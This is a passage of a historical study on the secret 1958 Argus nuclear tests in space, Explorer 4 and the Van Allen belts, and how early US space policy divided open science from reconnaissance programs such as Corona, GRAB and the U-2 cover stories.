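The Navy learned to navigate by satellite because two physicists happened to record Sputnik 1, but in the summer of 1958 the Pentagon deliberately used an IGY satellite for military purposes. The United States presented Explorer 4 as part of its program for the Year, to study radiation around the Earth. The satellite also had to observe Operation Argus, three secret nuclear explosions in space that were an attempt to create an artificial version of the radiation belts James Van Allen's group had just discovered.

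### The counter that read zero

Van Allen's group at the State University of Iowa had put a Geiger counter on Explorer 1 to measure cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Below about 1,000 kilometers the counter gave the readings physicists expected. Higher up, the count became very large and at times dropped abruptly to almost zero. Because the satellite had no tape recorder, the group received only short stretches of data and could not follow the change through a whole orbit.

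Explorer 3, which the Army launched on 26 March 1958, carried the recorder. NASA reports that ground stations received about 80 percent of its signals, far more than from Explorer 1. The new readings showed the same pattern.

A Geiger tube produces an electrical pulse for each particle, then needs a moment to recover. If particles arrive too quickly, the pulses become too weak for the circuit to count, so very intense radiation can produce a reading of zero. Carl McIlwain, one of Van Allen's students, confirmed this by exposing a similar tube to X-rays. McIlwain (1997) recalls in *Music and the Magnetosphere* that he came to Iowa in 1954 with a music degree, intending to study the physics of music.

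Van Allen announced the result on 1 May 1958 at a meeting of the American Physical Society, held at the National Academy of Sciences. He doubted that the equipment was at fault, because the two satellites had carried different instruments but behaved alike. He also thought it "extremely unlikely" that they had crossed regions that few cosmic rays could reach. The counters must have met radiation strong enough to cause more than 35,000 counts a second. He concluded that it consisted of charged particles, presumably protons and electrons, trapped by the Earth's magnetic field.

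Later probes found two main belts of trapped particles, and scientists named them after Van Allen. Derouin (2018), in *Operation Argus creates first anthropogenic space weather*, puts the inner belt between 1,000 and 6,000 kilometers above the Earth and the outer one between 13,000 and 60,000.

### How a magnetic field traps a particle

A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways, so the particle circles around a field line. Most particles also move along the line, which stretches the circle into a corkscrew. The Earth's field lines rise high above the equator, where the field is weak, and crowd together toward the poles, where it is strong. As a particle spirals into the stronger field, more of its motion goes into circling and less into moving along the line, until it stops advancing and spirals back. Its turning point follows from a simple rule:

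sin²α / B = constant

- α is the angle between the particle's motion and the field line.
- B is the strength of the field.

The particle turns back where α reaches 90 degrees. If α is 30 degrees at the equator, sin²α is one quarter, so the particle turns back where the field is four times as strong as at the equator. It then travels to a matching point in the other hemisphere and turns back again. A fast electron makes the round trip several times a second.

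The field is also slightly stronger on the side of each loop nearer the Earth, so the loops don't quite close and the electrons drift slowly eastward. *Operation Argus 1958*, the Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the tests (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), reports that electrons released at one place form a shell around the whole Earth within a few hours.

A particle that turns back too low collides with the air and loses its energy, sometimes causing a glow like a natural aurora. An electron that a bomb releases exactly at right angles to the magnetic field turns back at the height of the explosion, while all the others go lower before turning back. An explosion just above the atmosphere therefore loses most of its electrons almost at once.

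### Christofilos's proposal

Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, had proposed filling this trap before anyone knew that it was already filled naturally. He was born in Boston, grew up in Greece and trained as an engineer. While working for an elevator company there, he taught himself particle physics and independently worked out a method of focusing beams that became basic to particle accelerators. Derouin recounts that Christofilos sent a paper on the method to physicists in Berkeley, who passed it around without appreciating it.

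In late 1957 Christofilos began studying what a nuclear explosion several hundred miles up would do. The fragments of split atoms emit fast electrons as they decay. Near the ground, air stops these electrons within a few meters, but in space the Earth's magnetic field would trap many of them and spread them into a shell around the planet.

The Defense Department was interested because a bomb of several megatons might produce a shell dense enough to disrupt radio and radar. The electrons might also damage the arming and fuzing mechanisms of a ballistic missile warhead passing through the shell, or endanger spacecraft crews. According to Derouin, some people imagined a protective shield over the United States, while others thought a similar shell over the Soviet Union could interfere with its missiles and communications.

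Derouin also says that the discovery of the Van Allen belts helped prompt Argus, but the dates suggest it had less influence. James Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, called together a working group at Livermore in February 1958, when nobody yet understood Explorer 1's readings. Eisenhower approved a test of the idea on 6 March and the operation itself on 1 May, the day Van Allen announced his discovery.

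The historian James Fleming found in Van Allen's papers that Van Allen agreed to join the project after his press conference that same day. The Gazette (2010), an Iowa newspaper, reported this as a surprise. The military had already planned satellites to measure the electrons. They were included in an outline from early April, and by 25 April the Army's missile agency had the job of supplying them.

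### Three shots in the South Atlantic

The planners expected a moratorium on nuclear tests that fall, so they took only five months over an operation that would normally have needed a year or more. The new Advanced Research Projects Agency was in charge. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Operation Argus* credits the agency's chief scientist, Herbert York, who had previously run Livermore, with directing the operation.

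The Navy assembled nine ships and about 4,500 men as Task Force 88. The missile ship *Norton Sound*, from which Van Allen had fired Aerobee research rockets several years earlier, would launch the bombs on a three-stage missile called the X-17a. Only two of the missile's four test flights off California succeeded. In one of the failures, the last stage and the warhead container fell within 300 feet of the ship. The crew finished loading the three missiles for the nuclear shots two and a half hours before sailing.

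The missile could not climb very high, so the planners needed a place where a suitable magnetic field line came within its reach. They found one in the South Atlantic, far from shipping lanes. The site was just east of a region near Brazil where the field is unusually weak and trapped particles dip into the atmosphere, so electrons drifting east would travel most of the way around the Earth before reaching that region. The other end of the field line came down near the Azores, where the United States had an air base.

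Most of the men did not know where they were going or why. Officials encouraged the idea that the *Norton Sound* was preparing to fire missiles in the Pacific. The Atlantic ships had orders to test new equipment in a range of climates, and the *Albemarle*, which would observe from near the Azores, was supposedly on a routine cruise after repairs. When the *Norton Sound* met the other ships on 23 August, its crew signaled, "Doctor Livingstone, I presume?" The ships' cover stories were false, but Explorer 4 did have the scientific purpose that the public heard about.

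Each bomb yielded one to two kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Published figures for the heights of the explosions differ. *Operation Argus Surface Measurements* (Newman, Peterson and colleagues, 1961) gives one set, with margins of error, while Derouin gives another without explaining the difference.

| | Argus 1 | Argus 2 | Argus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 1958 | 27 August | 30 August | 6 September |
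| Height in the 1961 report | 161 ± 30 km | 293 ± 15 km | 750 ± 10 km |
| Height in the 2018 article | 200 km | 240 km | 540 km |
| Greatest height of the field line (1961 report) | 3,621 km | 6,398 km | 7,034 km |
| Life of the electron shell (2018 article) | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | About a month |

The two sets of figures differ most for the third shot, by 210 kilometers, which is far more than the stated error. Jones and colleagues give a range of 201 to 483 kilometers for all three shots, which doesn't fully fit either set. By all the figures, the third explosion was the highest, and none reached the minimum of 805 kilometers that Livermore had recommended in April.

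The first missile flew off course and its bomb exploded too low. Explorer 4 still detected a band of electrons about 200 miles thick above Haiti, Mexico and Baja California, where it counted two to five times the normal number of particles. Four sounding rockets launched from Florida and Puerto Rico detected nothing, so the task force moved south to bring the northern end of the field line closer to the observers.

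After the second shot, Explorer 4's data seemed to place the new shell in the same location as the first. The analysts eventually discovered that the satellite's predicted position was almost two minutes off, which put the shell more than 900 kilometers from its true position. Once they corrected the error, the shell's location matched the theoretical prediction. Sounding rockets from three sites also detected the shell. The third bomb reached its intended height and produced another shell in the expected place.

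The explosions were visible in both hemispheres. A pilot above the clouds saw the first explosion as a luminous ball several times as large as the moon, surrounded by a red ring. Officers on the *Albemarle*, near the Azores, saw a green and then red aurora appear within seconds of the third explosion.

Argus proved that a bomb could create a shell of trapped electrons, but the evidence that such a shell would make a useful weapon was much weaker. Jones and colleagues say that the shell degraded radar signals. Newman and colleagues report that radar picked up echoes from the auroras and that one British radio station's signal weakened temporarily, but their instruments did not detect the radio noise that trapped electrons might have produced. Tests of such small bombs could not have shown what an explosion of several megatons would do. Derouin says that officials judged the shells too short-lived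 for military use.

### An IGY satellite with a second task

The Army launched Explorer 4 on 26 July 1958 with two Geiger counters and two scintillation counters, which detect radiation by the flashes it causes in certain materials. One Geiger counter had a lead shield. The other could handle radiation 1,500 times as intense as the level that had overwhelmed the earlier counters. With these instruments, Van Allen's group could map the natural belts and then look for a sudden increase in radiation after each explosion.

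NASA's history presents Explorer 4's orbit, inclined at 50 degrees to the equator, as a way to explore the belts along a different path from the earlier Explorers, but Jones and colleagues say the planners chose it to cross the predicted artificial belt. The launch date mattered just as much to the planners, because they needed to measure the natural radiation before Argus, which they could not postpone. The satellite also observed two much larger explosions above Johnston Island in the Pacific, on 31 July and in August. A second satellite, Explorer 5, failed to reach orbit.

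Van Allen missed the IGY assembly in Moscow that summer because, as he told Walsh, he was "up to [his] ears" in work on Explorers 4 and 5 and on Argus. Argus was secret, so he could hardly have given the Soviet organizers this reason.

Richard Porter, who headed the US National Committee's satellite panel, also learned of Argus before the explosions, no later than when a reporter asked him about it. The Minitrack network and the Smithsonian's optical stations, both built for the IGY, tracked Explorer 4 for the secret project. Jones and colleagues list them among the supporting organizations but do not say how many of their staff knew about the bombs.

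### What other stations recorded

The task force's planners wanted secrecy partly because Argus would disturb the upper atmosphere worldwide. Any country with instruments in the right places could have learned from it, and the IGY had set up such instruments on every continent. The planners could not stop foreign stations from recording an effect, so they tried to keep foreign scientists from knowing when to look and what had caused it.

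After the tests, Newman and colleagues searched these stations' records. They found effects in Iceland and Sweden and at French magnetic stations in France, Algeria and Antarctica. They also found from IGY records at the World Data Center in Slough, England, that sporadic E (patches of unusually dense ionization about 100 kilometers up) increased significantly after the third shot. Newman and colleagues do not say whether anyone had told the foreign observers about Argus, but the secrecy rules make it unlikely.

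Natural magnetic storms made some of this evidence uncertain. One occurred during the first shot and another in the days before the third. Two French stations recorded slight changes in radio signals, but similar changes occurred elsewhere in their records. Instruments in New Zealand and Spain recorded nothing.

The arrangement favored the secret project. Its analysts could use open IGY records because they knew the time of each explosion to a hundredth of a second. A scientist at one of the stations had the same readings but would have looked for a natural cause. But secrecy also deprived the project of observers. Newman and colleagues complain that security rules made it "difficult or impossible" to use other research groups effectively. The University of Alaska, for example, received a warning before the first shot but was hard to reach before the others.

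It is less clear that the United States broke its promises about data. The IGY's rules on rockets called for a report within two weeks of each firing, but the sixteen sounding rockets that the Air Force fired during the first two Argus tests belonged to a secret project, not to the IGY. The guide to the World Data Centers did require the United States to publish Explorer 4's telemetered data by September 1959, a rule that American negotiators had fought to include. The government disclosed Argus six months before that deadline.

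The secrecy was harder to reconcile with the US National Committee's 1955 promise to share complete information about its satellites. Other countries knew that Explorer 4 measured radiation, but not that some of that radiation would come from American bombs. Anyone analyzing its August and September readings without knowing this could have mistaken an artificial shell of radiation for a natural one. Publishing the data without disclosing the explosions would have technically kept the promise while misleading the people it was supposed to help.

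### The story that the Times held

The New York Times learned of the plans for Argus well before the explosions, from a source who had not asked for confidentiality. After one of its journalists consulted Porter, the Advanced Research Projects Agency urgently asked the paper not to publish in advance. The Times agreed and limited knowledge of the project to two staff members. Officials repeatedly assured the paper that it would get enough notice to print the story first.

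In early 1959 the newspaper wrote to Killian that it doubted it could hold back even a limited account much longer, because other reporters seemed to be getting close. A New Zealand scientist had published a report of an aurora over Samoa after one of the Johnston Island explosions. The newspaper had also consulted about six scientists who knew the project and its military uses. All thought that an account without the exact height, yield and location would reveal nothing new, and most favored publication. The newspaper's strongest argument was that the United States had long campaigned for a firm commitment to release IGY satellite data, and that it was inconceivable for the country to back down.

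Van Allen made his own case to Killian in a letter of 21 February, which Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, reproduces in *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)*. He argued that continued classification served little practical purpose. Scientists without access to secrets already knew the basic idea, he wrote, and the Soviet Union could carry out a similar test and take the credit. He warned that the United States might be "'Sputniked'" again. (Derouin says that he wrote to Eisenhower, but the archived letter is addressed to Killian.) Van Allen was not neutral, since he had helped run the experiment and wanted to publish its results.

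The Defense Department was already working to declassify Argus when the Times called to say it was about to publish. Officials decided to release as much as they could at the same time, and the story appeared on 19 March 1959. The headline called Argus the "Greatest Scientific Experiment Ever Conducted", close to Van Allen's own description in his letter. The National Academy of Sciences held a symposium on the results that spring, and Van Allen and Christofilos published papers.

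Other reactions were more mixed. Time wrote that disturbing the heavens in this way "almost seemed impudence", but most of its criticism concerned secrecy. Scientists complained that the Defense Department had told only a handful of electronics experts to watch for radio effects. They also thought six months should have been enough to publish the data, and some suspected there might never be a full report.

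They were right to expect a long wait for the details. In 1982 the government released a history by Jones and colleagues as part of a review of servicemen's exposure to radiation. It described the ships, missiles and cover stories, but the exact heights of the explosions were still secret. The Defense Nuclear Agency released a version of the 1961 report in 1984 that included the heights but had other passages removed.

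Argus was scientifically useful because it gave physicists electrons from a known source, released at a known time and place, whereas they did not know when or how particles had entered the natural belts. They could watch the shell form, measure its thickness and see how long it lasted. Secrecy contributed nothing to these results and reduced the number of people who could observe them. The United States kept the test secret to deny the Soviet Union the data and to avoid a political dispute. An advance announcement might have led to protests strong enough to stop the test.

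The Times's six scientists had considered what disclosure might reveal to an enemy. With hindsight, Wellerstein raises a more basic objection, asking whether other people should have had a say before the explosions took place. A few officials and scientists approved an experiment that affected the whole planet, and nobody outside their circle could check their predictions. The Argus bombs were small and the electrons soon disappeared, but the much larger Starfish explosion of 1962 unexpectedly disabled several satellites.

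### The question in Moscow

In July 1959 Van Allen went to a conference in Moscow, where Leonid Sedov invited him to speak at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Van Allen was uneasy about traveling alone to the outskirts of the city, so he persuaded two American colleagues to come, reasoning that "somebody would notice" if three of them disappeared.

He spoke for about two hours, with slides, and remembered being asked some very searching questions. One was how he knew that the radiation he had discovered did not come from an American nuclear test. The question was reasonable, because he had recently helped to make an artificial radiation belt in secret.

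Van Allen had measurements that answered the question, and he could cite them because the Argus results were now public. Electrons from the bombs had a different range of energies from those in the natural belts, so the two were easy to tell apart. This difference was better evidence than the fading of the Argus shells within weeks, because electrons from an explosion at a greater height can last much longer.

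Yuri Galperin, the young Soviet physicist who interpreted for him, described the meeting in a letter to Van Allen in December 2000. The Academy had cleared its main hall except for a single table with one chair for each person. Somebody had decided that the numbers of Soviet and American participants should be equal. Galperin already worked on radiation in space, and he believed that the organizers had chosen him partly to limit how many people would hear the Americans. Van Allen remembered 12 to 15 people at the table.

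Galperin was so anxious to translate exactly that he kept interrupting the speakers to ask what they meant. He wrote that the Soviet participants were all impressed by the Americans' generosity in sharing data from "such a specific experiment".

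## Dividing space work between NASA and the military

On 29 July 1958, three days after the Army launched Explorer 4, President Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Until then the armed services had launched every American satellite, including those that carried civilian scientists' instruments, so a single satellite could serve both the IGY and a secret test. The Act gave open research its own civilian agency, but NASA and the military continued to share rockets and staff, and officials still described secret flights as research.

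### Two decisions in early 1958

In November 1957 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, proposed putting the military's space projects under one office above the rival services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, as did General Schriever, who thought it would duplicate his own organization. According to the historian Dwayne Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, Eisenhower sided with McElroy because he suspected the services of using Sputnik to expand their roles. The Air Force's wish list soon included nuclear rockets to supply bases on the Moon. The new office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), opened in February 1958 and took over the military space programs.

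Nobody had decided who should run scientific space projects. At the end of December James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had outlined two options. The Defense Department could set up a central space laboratory that also did basic research, or the government could build a civilian agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which ran aircraft research. Killian did not choose between them, but he warned that the program had to attract the best scientists and not just "space cadets".

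Eisenhower at first preferred to leave all space work with the Defense Department. On 4 February he told Republican senators that military projects mattered most and that a second agency would duplicate their work. Killian doubted that the military would look after the interests of civilian scientists. Vice President Nixon argued that an entirely separate civilian program would most improve the country's standing abroad. The Joint Chiefs never fully accepted this ranking. Their chairman, General Nathan Twining, wrote that August that leadership in civilian space work brought prestige, but leadership in military space work was a matter of survival.

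On 7 February Killian returned to the White House with Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, who had led the intelligence section of the Killian panel. They proposed a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. It would be ready sooner than WS-117L, the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite. Eisenhower approved the idea and gave the project, which became Corona, to ARPA and the CIA. Speed was one reason for starting a new project and secrecy was another, because newspapers were already calling the Air Force's project "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky", according to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019).

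Eisenhower therefore approved the secret satellite about a month before he approved the open agency on 5 March, and Killian was involved in both decisions. Three weeks later the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Killian chaired, made the public case for space research in *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958). The committee gave four reasons for going into space: curiosity, defense, prestige and scientific knowledge. It acknowledged that the rockets came from "a purely military enterprise" and suggested the IGY as a possible model for international space exploration.

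The administration sent its bill to Congress on 2 April. Congress added a National Aeronautics and Space Council, chaired by the President, to coordinate policy. NASA opened on 1 October with NACA's laboratories and staff, and Eisenhower transferred Vanguard from the Navy to NASA the same day.

### Where the Act drew the line

| Section of the Space Act | General rule | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
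| 102 | A civilian agency directs American space activities | The Defense Department directs those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense |
| 203 | NASA provides for the "widest practicable and appropriate" release of information about its work | NASA judges what is practicable and appropriate |
| 204 | NASA and the Defense Department keep each other "fully and currently informed" through a liaison committee | Either can take a dispute to the President |
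| 206 | The President reports to Congress every year on all agencies' space work | Classified information stays out unless the President releases it |
| 303 | The public can inspect NASA's information | NASA withholds what is classified or what another law protects, but not from the responsible committees of Congress |

The word "primarily" was open to dispute. Weather, communications and navigation satellites all had both civilian and military uses, and Day calls the line between the two "purposely blurry". Congress left doubtful cases to the President. Eisenhower settled the most important one in August 1958, when he gave human spaceflight to NASA. The Air Force had wanted it, but mainly to study how the body reacted to space, and that research now clearly belonged to NASA.

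The rules on information were clearer, and stronger than those of the IGY, which had let whoever launched a rocket decide when to release the raw data. Section 303 of the Act made NASA's information public unless a specific law or a security classification kept it secret. The Act also required NASA to give the military any discovery with military value, and Congress counted NASA as a defense agency for the purposes of the patent secrecy law.

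### The classified policy

While Congress was debating the bill, the National Security Council's staff wrote a secret policy to go with it, NSC 5814 of 20 June 1958. They divided the work between a civilian agency and the Defense Department in almost the same words as the Act, but also observed that any use of space, whatever its purpose, might have some military application. One of their objectives was to help in "opening up" the Soviet Bloc through "improved intelligence and programs of scientific cooperation", two activities that the Act was about to assign to different agencies.

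The drafters advised officials deciding what to classify to consider the Soviet lead and the faster progress that more openness might bring. They were also cautious about the legal precedent that Donald Quarles thought Sputnik had set. They wrote that governments might have tacitly consented to scientific satellites during the IGY, but that this consent did not necessarily cover other kinds of satellite, or scientific ones afterward. Corona test flights began two months after the IGY ended. Describing them as scientific would at least keep them close to the kind of satellite that other governments had accepted.

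Even this secret paper hid Corona by omission. An annex on planned launches openly lists the Argus satellites and later reconnaissance flights on Atlas rockets. It also lists up to nineteen flights on the smaller Thor missile, which Corona would use, but describes them only as tests of the second stage and instruments.

NASA's leaders soon helped make classified policy. NASA's deputy administrator chaired the committee that drafted the next version, NSC 5918, and the CIA and the Joint Chiefs had advisory members on it, according to a covering note in the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959). The draft had a section on reconnaissance satellites. The version that Eisenhower approved in January 1960 directed officials to consider claiming a right of transit for any orbiting object "not equipped to inflict injury or damage", a category that would include satellites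 with cameras. It also directed the government to outdo the Soviet Union in releasing scientific information.

### Shared rockets and a failed committee

NASA began without the means to launch its own satellites. It took over the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Explorer program in December 1958. The Army was more reluctant to give up Wernher von Braun's group, which did not finish moving to NASA until July 1960. Even then NASA depended on the Air Force for the Atlas missile, ground stations and the launch range at Cape Canaveral. The two sides had agreed in November 1959 on how NASA would pay for such help.

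The liaison committee was supposed to prevent duplication, but it failed because the Air Force kept some of its plans secret from NASA. At a meeting in December 1958, NASA described Vega, an upper stage it planned to put on the Atlas. The Air Force described its own upper stages but left out the Agena B, which it was considering for Corona and other reconnaissance satellites. NASA signed contracts for Vega the following spring, while the Air Force went ahead with the Agena B without telling NASA. NASA canceled Vega in December 1959, when its managers finally learned enough about the Agena B to see that Vega was redundant. The duplication had cost $16 million, and government auditors put most of the blame on the Air Force. Eisenhower had predicted that having two agencies would lead to duplication. The law required the Air Force to inform NASA, however, and its failure to do so was as much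 a cause as the existence of a second agency. A new coordinating board replaced the committee in September 1960.

Staff also moved between NASA and the military. In April 1960 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, wrote to his officers telling them to lend NASA key people, even if this somewhat hurt the Air Force. He expected NASA to be closely associated with the military, "if not eventually combined" with it. Somebody leaked the letter to Overton Brooks, the chairman of the House space committee, who took it to mean that White expected the military to take over NASA.

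### Corona as Discoverer

Corona was to fly from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where anyone outside the fence could watch the launches. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, sent the White House a plan for explaining the launches on 5 November 1958, five weeks after NASA opened. In *Project CORONA*, Bissell (1958) accepted that it was too late to deny that the United States was developing a reconnaissance satellite. He proposed to keep acknowledging the larger satellite, by then called Sentry, which was to be launched on an Atlas rocket, and to present Corona's flights on Thor rockets as an entirely separate program of research and engineering. He called this program Discovery, which was later changed to Discoverer.

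Each of Discoverer's suspicious features needed an innocent explanation. Bissell first needed a logical reason for ARPA to be involved, which was harder to give now that the country had a civilian agency for space science. He proposed saying that Discoverer would develop equipment useful for both military and scientific purposes. He explained the polar orbit, which would take the satellite over the whole Soviet Union, by geography. Florida was crowded, so the flights had to leave from California, where safety rules prevented a launch to the east and a launch to the west would lose too much speed. That left only the south. The capsule, in his explanation, had to come back because some flights would carry live animals, and the results would contribute to a joint NASA and ARPA program to put a man in space.

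Much of the cover story was true, but it falsely claimed that Discoverer had nothing to do with reconnaissance. The flights did test engines, stabilization and recovery, and Bissell wanted several real research payloads so that the program would "live out" the story. The U.S. Air Force's *Biomedical Space Specimen Fact Sheet* told the press that the four black mice due to ride in Discoverer III were "not ordinary mice" but had been selected and trained for the trip. The satellite failed to reach orbit. Lockheed, the main contractor, also produced a 116-page report on instruments for measuring radiation from Discoverer orbits. A blog post, *The press release of the Corona Project Cover Story* (2006), reproduces the report's abstract but mistakenly calls Discoverer nonexistent. Bissell also prepared a more detailed, partly classified version of the cover story to deceive engineers and servicemen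 with security clearances who might otherwise guess the truth.

By the following spring the technical press had guessed that Discoverer was testing equipment for Sentry. The CIA's *Project CORONA* (1959), a memorandum of 17 March, recommended tacitly accepting this guess, because it was partly true and explained why the same companies worked on both. Officials feared well-informed guesses more than leaks. When they traced a correct rumor to its source, they usually told the person that a secret program existed and made him responsible for protecting it.

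The CIA was only cautiously optimistic that the cover story would last through 1960. If it became less believable, the memorandum suggested, the government might do better to reveal Corona's purpose "in a carefully contrived manner". The agency evidently did not assume that exposure would end the program, and it left foreign policymakers to judge how important concealment was. NASA's head, T. Keith Glennan, knew the truth. Bissell (1959) reported in *Project CORONA*, a covering letter written six days before the memorandum, that Glennan had reviewed the plan to extend the flights.

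On 19 August 1960 an aircraft caught a satellite's capsule of exposed film as it parachuted down. The satellite had made 17 orbits, seven of them over closed territory, according to a classified history that three retired participants wrote for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which later ran such satellites. The photographs helped to show that there was no missile gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* reported that the government did not declassify them until 1995. By then disclosure did no harm, but in 1960 it might have brought the diplomatic protests that officials had been trying to avoid since 1955.

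### A solar experiment and a radar receiver

The Naval Research Laboratory used a working scientific experiment as cover for its own reconnaissance satellite, GRAB (Galactic Radiation and Background). Some of the Vanguard engineers who had stayed with the Navy built it. One set of instruments measured radiation from the Sun, as the radio scientists' union had proposed in 1954. The other picked up pulses from Soviet air-defense radars and relayed them to ground stations abroad. Radar beams travel in straight lines, so they continue past the horizon into space. From 500 miles up, GRAB could detect radars deep inside the Soviet Union that aircraft flying along the border could not.

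Eisenhower approved GRAB's launch on 5 May 1960, and it went into orbit on 22 June on the same rocket as a Navy Transit navigation satellite. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *GRAB, first reconnaissance satellite, launched* (2024) calls it the world's first reconnaissance satellite because it was operating before Corona returned any film. A 1998 Navy release, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, confirms that press statements at the time described only the solar experiment.

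The Navy described that experiment accurately to the public, and it gave scientists useful results about the Sun's effect on the upper atmosphere. But the Navy misled the public by naming the satellite as if it studied the galaxy, which nothing on board did, and by not mentioning the second instrument, a radar receiver. According to Parry (2020), in *GRAB I, First Operational Intelligence Satellite*, the project was originally called Tattletale and was renamed after a partial public disclosure. The Navy still kept the radar receiver secret until 1998, 36 years after the last GRAB satellite stopped working.

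### The weather flight that NASA announced

Since 1956, NACA had lent its name to the cover story that the U-2 studied the weather. NASA inherited this arrangement when it absorbed NACA. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 with a missile near Sverdlovsk and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

Officials in Washington thought the U-2 pilot was dead. According to Weapons and Warfare, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster later recalled being told that the plane would almost certainly disintegrate and that no pilot would survive. Officials had a cover plan ready by 2 May. On 5 May NASA announced that one of its weather research aircraft was missing and might have strayed off course after the pilot "reported difficulties with his oxygen equipment". NASA's *U-2* now identifies those words as part of a cover story. Reporters were shown a U-2 in NASA markings that Reade, in *U-2 Spyplanes*,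 calls fictitious. The next day the State Department (1960) repeated the weather story in a formal note to Moscow and asked what had happened to the pilot.

A few details in the note were correct. The plane was unarmed, and Powers was a civilian normally based at Adana in Turkey. But he had taken off from Pakistan to photograph the Soviet Union, and he did not work for NASA. On 7 May, according to DocsTeach's *Cover Plan for Downed U-2 Flight*, Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot and much of the aircraft. Within days, the American government admitted the flight's purpose.

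Khrushchev used the affair to break up a summit meeting in Paris that month, and Eisenhower ended piloted reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union. The damage to NASA is harder to measure. In a January policy paper, NASA had complained that people now believed Soviet claims about space, and had proposed to compete by being more open. Four months later it issued a false statement under its own name, which gave other governments reason to question its later statements.

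### What the separation protected

Open science benefited from the separation chiefly because scientists gained an agency that had to publish unless it could cite a reason for secrecy. The secret programs also benefited. Corona stayed with the CIA and the Defense Department, where the Air Force took over ARPA's part in late 1959. Neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had NASA's duty to inform the public, and NASA's well-publicized flights made it easier to present the American space program as peaceful. Killian and Eisenhower probably wanted both results, since they planned the open agency and the secret satellite within weeks of each other.

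Formal separation did much less to stop officials from using science as a disguise. This harmed science least when the research was real and scientists received the results, as they did from GRAB. GRAB's real research does not fully explain why its secret lasted and the U-2's did not. Soviet investigators could examine the U-2's wreckage and question its pilot, but they could not inspect a satellite 500 miles up, so an entirely false account of GRAB might have lasted just as long.

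None of the three reconnaissance craft belonged to NASA, yet Bissell used NASA's astronaut program to explain Discoverer, and the agency's press office vouched for the U-2. The Space Act regulated how NASA handled its own information but did not stop other agencies from using NASA's reputation, and in May 1960 NASA's managers cooperated.

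## Continuing cooperation through COSPAR

NASA gave American space scientists a permanent agency, but the IGY's international organization was temporary. CSAGI was to close at the end of June 1959. Satellites would still pass over every country after that, and scientists would still need to know what each government had launched and where to find it. On 2 October 1957, two days before the launch of Sputnik 1, a working group at the Washington conference had already called for a small "permanent" group to coordinate work on rockets and satellites "during the IGY and after", according to the minutes that Walsh found.

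The International Council of Scientific Unions took up the idea a year later. At its Washington assembly in October 1958, it founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), initially for one year. *Bulletin n° 118* (1959) of URSI, the international union of radio scientists, reprints a United Nations report on how the committee worked.

### Seats for the Soviet bloc

COSPAR's founders wanted scientists everywhere to be able to use satellites and space probes for research and to exchange the results. They limited the committee to "fundamental research". The *Charter of COSPAR*, reprinted in 1986, adds that the committee would "not normally concern itself" with propulsion, rocket construction, guidance or control. Both launching countries kept these subjects secret, so neither would have joined a committee that expected to discuss them.

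The first membership rules gave seats to nine scientific unions and ten national academies. Seven of the academies came from countries that launched satellites or had large rocket programs, and they were to pay the whole $55,000 budget. The other three came from countries that tracked satellites, and would rotate. The Soviet Union was the only communist country among the ten.

Soviet delegates attended COSPAR's first meeting, in London in November 1958. For the second, at The Hague the following March, the Soviet Academy replaced Anatoly Blagonravov with Yevgeny Fedorov, who was reputed to be the main link between Soviet space scientists and their government. Fedorov demanded seats for the Soviet Union's allies and separate seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia. The Americans compared admitting the two republics to admitting Texas and New York, although both republics already had seats at the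 United Nations. When the committee refused, Fedorov read what sounded like a prepared statement that the Soviet Union could not take part.

Richard Porter, the American delegate, then proposed admitting any country that was doing space research in some way. The committee agreed, and also reserved one vice-presidency for an American and one for a Soviet scientist. The details took longer, and the United Nations report, written after the meeting, still described the membership rules as "under revision". But the Soviet Union stayed, and Blagonravov returned. SpacePolicyOnline's *Len Fisk Elected First American President of COSPAR* reports that the president was by custom a European. The committee did not elect an American until 2014.

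### The deadlock at the United Nations

An argument about committee seats delayed the United Nations for much longer. In November 1958 the United States and 19 other countries proposed a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. The Soviet Union proposed a preparatory group of eleven, with four communist members, three Western powers, and Argentina, India, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria). The General Assembly instead set up a committee of 18 with three communist members.

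The Soviet government considered this "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers", according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused to attend. India and the United Arab Republic also stayed away because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union. The remaining 13 countries met in May and June 1959 and advised against creating a United Nations space agency.

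Later that year, according to UNOOSA's *COPUOS History*, the General Assembly replaced the committee with a permanent one of 24 members. Seven were communist, a larger share than before, but the committee was still slow to start. In the minutes of a 1962 United Nations meeting, the Soviet delegate, Morozov, describes it as only then "initiating its work".

Soviet officials made the same complaint about both committees and won a larger share in both, so scientists had such quarrels too. The scientists settled theirs sooner because less depended on the outcome, and a country that lost a vote in COSPAR lost very little. COSPAR's national members were academies, and the Council had declared in October 1958 that taking part did not imply recognition of any government. A special committee of the Council also could not arbitrate between its members.

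The United Nations committee also had to consider space law, which could affect reconnaissance. In January 1959, a few weeks before the first Corona test flight, the Soviet jurist E. Korovin wrote that governments need not tolerate foreign intelligence gathering just because it took place in space, and that they could answer it with protests and nonmilitary reprisals. A compromise on reconnaissance would have been far harder to reach than one on COSPAR's vice-presidencies.

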